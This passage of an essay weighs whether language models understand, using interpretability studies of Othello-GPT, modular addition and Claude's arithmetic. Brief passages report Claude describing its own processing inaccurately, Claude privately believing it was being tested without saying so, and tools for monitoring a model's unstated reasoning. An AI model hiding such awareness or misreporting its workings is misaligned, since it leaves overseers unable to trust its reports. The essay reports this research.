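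The researchers also drew the maps that the networks' routes implied. These maps included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. Occasional mistakes in the routes can't easily explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's actual layout.

However, a network with an impossible map can still navigate well. The map in the main part of the paper comes from another network, trained on random walks through the city. That network produced valid routes 97% of the time when the researchers replaced half of its turns. It may have learned the streets well enough to recover from detours while still making errors that don't fit any single map.

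Vafa and colleagues' behavioural tests found a problem that the probe had missed, because a model can encode the current intersection without encoding how the streets connect. The tests also distinguished between two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games passed, but one trained on about 112,000 championship games usually responded differently to two openings that led to the same board, and it failed immediately when the researchers forced unexpected moves.

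### Three levels of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use findings like these to distinguish three levels of understanding. They start from the idea that understanding means grasping how things are connected.

Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activations, called a feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to the bridge's name, to descriptions in several languages and to photographs, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present in the input. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. The feature can therefore affect what Claude writes, though such an extreme setting is weaker evidence of what the feature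 does in ordinary use.

State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, and keeps track of facts that change. Beckmann and Queloz use Othello-GPT as their example of tracking changing facts. The version trained on championship games took account of squares all over the board, as expert players do, which they regard as a sign that it grasped the board as a whole. That interpretation is doubtful, because this is the version that failed Vafa and colleagues' tests. It may have responded to distant squares because of accidental patterns in its much smaller set of games.

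Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with a rule that connects them. One example is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 from any sum of 113 or more. The sum of 55 and 71 is 126, which becomes 13, just as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. There are only 12,769 such sums, and the network began by memorising the ones in its training set. It did poorly on the others at first, but after about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

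The researchers found that the network had learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles using trigonometry. To add a and b, it gave each possible answer c a score that was roughly

score(c) = sum of cos(2πk × (a + b − c) / 113) over several values of k

For the right answer, every cosine is 1. If the network used only k = 1, the neighbouring answers would each score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score to distinguish reliably. The network used five values of k, so wrong answers that scored well on one scored badly on others. The researchers disabled either this mechanism or everything else at various points in training, and saw that the mechanism was developing while the network still relied on memorised answers.

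This is excellent evidence against memorisation, but calling it understanding is more controversial. A wall clock also adds hours by turning through angles, and nobody credits it with understanding a principle. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network found its method from examples, while a clockmaker built the method into the clock. But then whether we credit the network with understanding depends partly on how its mechanism arose, which someone who looked only at the finished mechanism couldn't see.

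### Several methods at once

Beckmann and Queloz also have reservations. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, some general and some crude. In one study they cite, Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that mattered only for particular inputs. The model lost much of its ability to recite passages and answer factual questions from memory, but could still mostly reason logically. Even Othello-GPT combines its internal representation of the board with shortcuts, such as favouring edge squares late in the game.

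A model's sounder mechanisms don't always determine its answer. Researchers have found one that handles the logical form of an argument, but others that respond to the argument's content can overwhelm it. For example, a model is less likely to accept a valid argument if it concludes that some apples are institutions than if it concludes that all apples are fruits. Beckmann and Queloz think people are better than models at overriding their shortcuts and looking for a few principles that explain many facts. They also doubted how well models could discover new principles after training, citing Chollet's grid puzzles. That doubt now looks partly out of date, given how well newer models do on the public puzzles.

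A language model can use a mixture of methods even for simple addition. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One mechanism produced an estimate of about 92, another computed the last digit, 5, and a third gave the last two digits as 95. Together they produced the right answer. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it instead described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

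Claude's explanation of what it had done was wrong, but this isn't good evidence that it doesn't understand addition. Most cyclists will say that they turn left by steering left, although they first steer slightly to the right, and they can still ride. Claude got the sum right and described a correct way to do it. It apparently lacked an accurate account of its own processing, but understanding that processing is different from understanding addition.

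### What researchers can read in current models

Tracing how a model does one sum explains only a small part of the model. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how models work. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams wanted their research to be useful for AI safety sooner, so the change doesn't mean they had found no understanding in the models.

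Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present one of the new methods in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one copy of a model to describe a list of activations in words, and another copy to reconstruct the activations from that description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but hadn't said so.

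If the second copy can reconstruct the activations, the description must contain information about them. But the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the two copies might use words in a way that misleads human readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main cases with other methods, including changes to the prompt. Anthropic already uses such tools for some of its monitoring, though Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

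Other tools read out the concepts a model represents partway through processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps a model uses, though they present the work as preliminary. Such tools are becoming more important because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Suppose an examiner asks a model for 47 + 35 in base 9 and it replies "83" with no working. A tool that found the carried 1 inside the model would give her a step to investigate. To test whether the model used that 1, she would still have to change it to a 0 and see whether the answer became 73.

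Some researchers are more optimistic about a full explanation. Many have thought that networks save space by having each neuron (a single unit in a layer) help represent many unrelated things. For example, a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. He reports that ordinary design improvements made 99–100% of the neurons in a similar model's last layer easy to interpret, and that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. He calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers can tell what most neurons represent, but they still have to work out how the neurons together produce a proof or a joke.

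### Whether looking inside escapes the circle

None of these findings would persuade a follower of Searle. The man in the Chinese room could do all of Othello-GPT's calculations with pencil and paper. If someone changed the numbers for one disc, he would produce a move for the edited board without knowing that the numbers represented a board. A network that understands Othello and one that only manipulates symbols correctly would both contain this mechanism. The likelihood ratio between those two explanations is therefore 1, as it was for their behaviour.

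But critics have also made claims about how models work. If Othello-GPT relied only on superficial patterns in its training text, researchers should not find an internal representation of the board that they can edit to change its moves. The experiments found one, which is strong evidence against that explanation for this model. A critic can still argue that no formal mechanism could ever amount to understanding, but this is Searle's original premise and needs its own defence.

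Supporters can also argue in a circle. If someone defines understanding as making connections and then looks for mechanisms that connect things, any network that generalises well is likely to pass. Beckmann and Queloz state their definition openly, and many philosophers share it, but someone who thinks understanding requires experience could accept all their evidence and still reject their conclusion. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg are more cautious and define only what it takes for a network to contain a model of the world. Their definition excludes a lookup table, even one that predicts every position in noughts and crosses correctly.

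When a model contains many mechanisms, supporters can also point to the one that follows logical form, while critics point to the ones that overwhelm it. Before anyone looks inside the model, both sides should therefore agree on the task, which mechanisms would count as a pass or a failure, and how much of the model's performance a mechanism must explain. Researchers can measure a mechanism's contribution by disabling it. If the model does just as well without it, something else can do the same job, and the mechanism is weak evidence about how the model normally succeeds.

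The condition that people take the same test is harder to meet. Teachers decide that pupils understand fractions without examining their brains, and nobody can trace how a person adds 36 and 59 in as much detail as researchers can for Claude. Beckmann and Queloz therefore make an uneven comparison between mechanisms found inside models and what people achieve when they think carefully. Psychologists have long known that people, too, accept a valid argument more readily when its conclusion is believable.

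We still have good reason to look inside models more often than people, because a model is more likely to have memorised the answers. But a method shouldn't count against a model just because it is unfamiliar. If a brain scan showed that an accountant estimates the size of each sum and works out the last digit separately, her clients would still say she understands addition, as long as she could explain it, find mistakes and add numbers she had never seen before.
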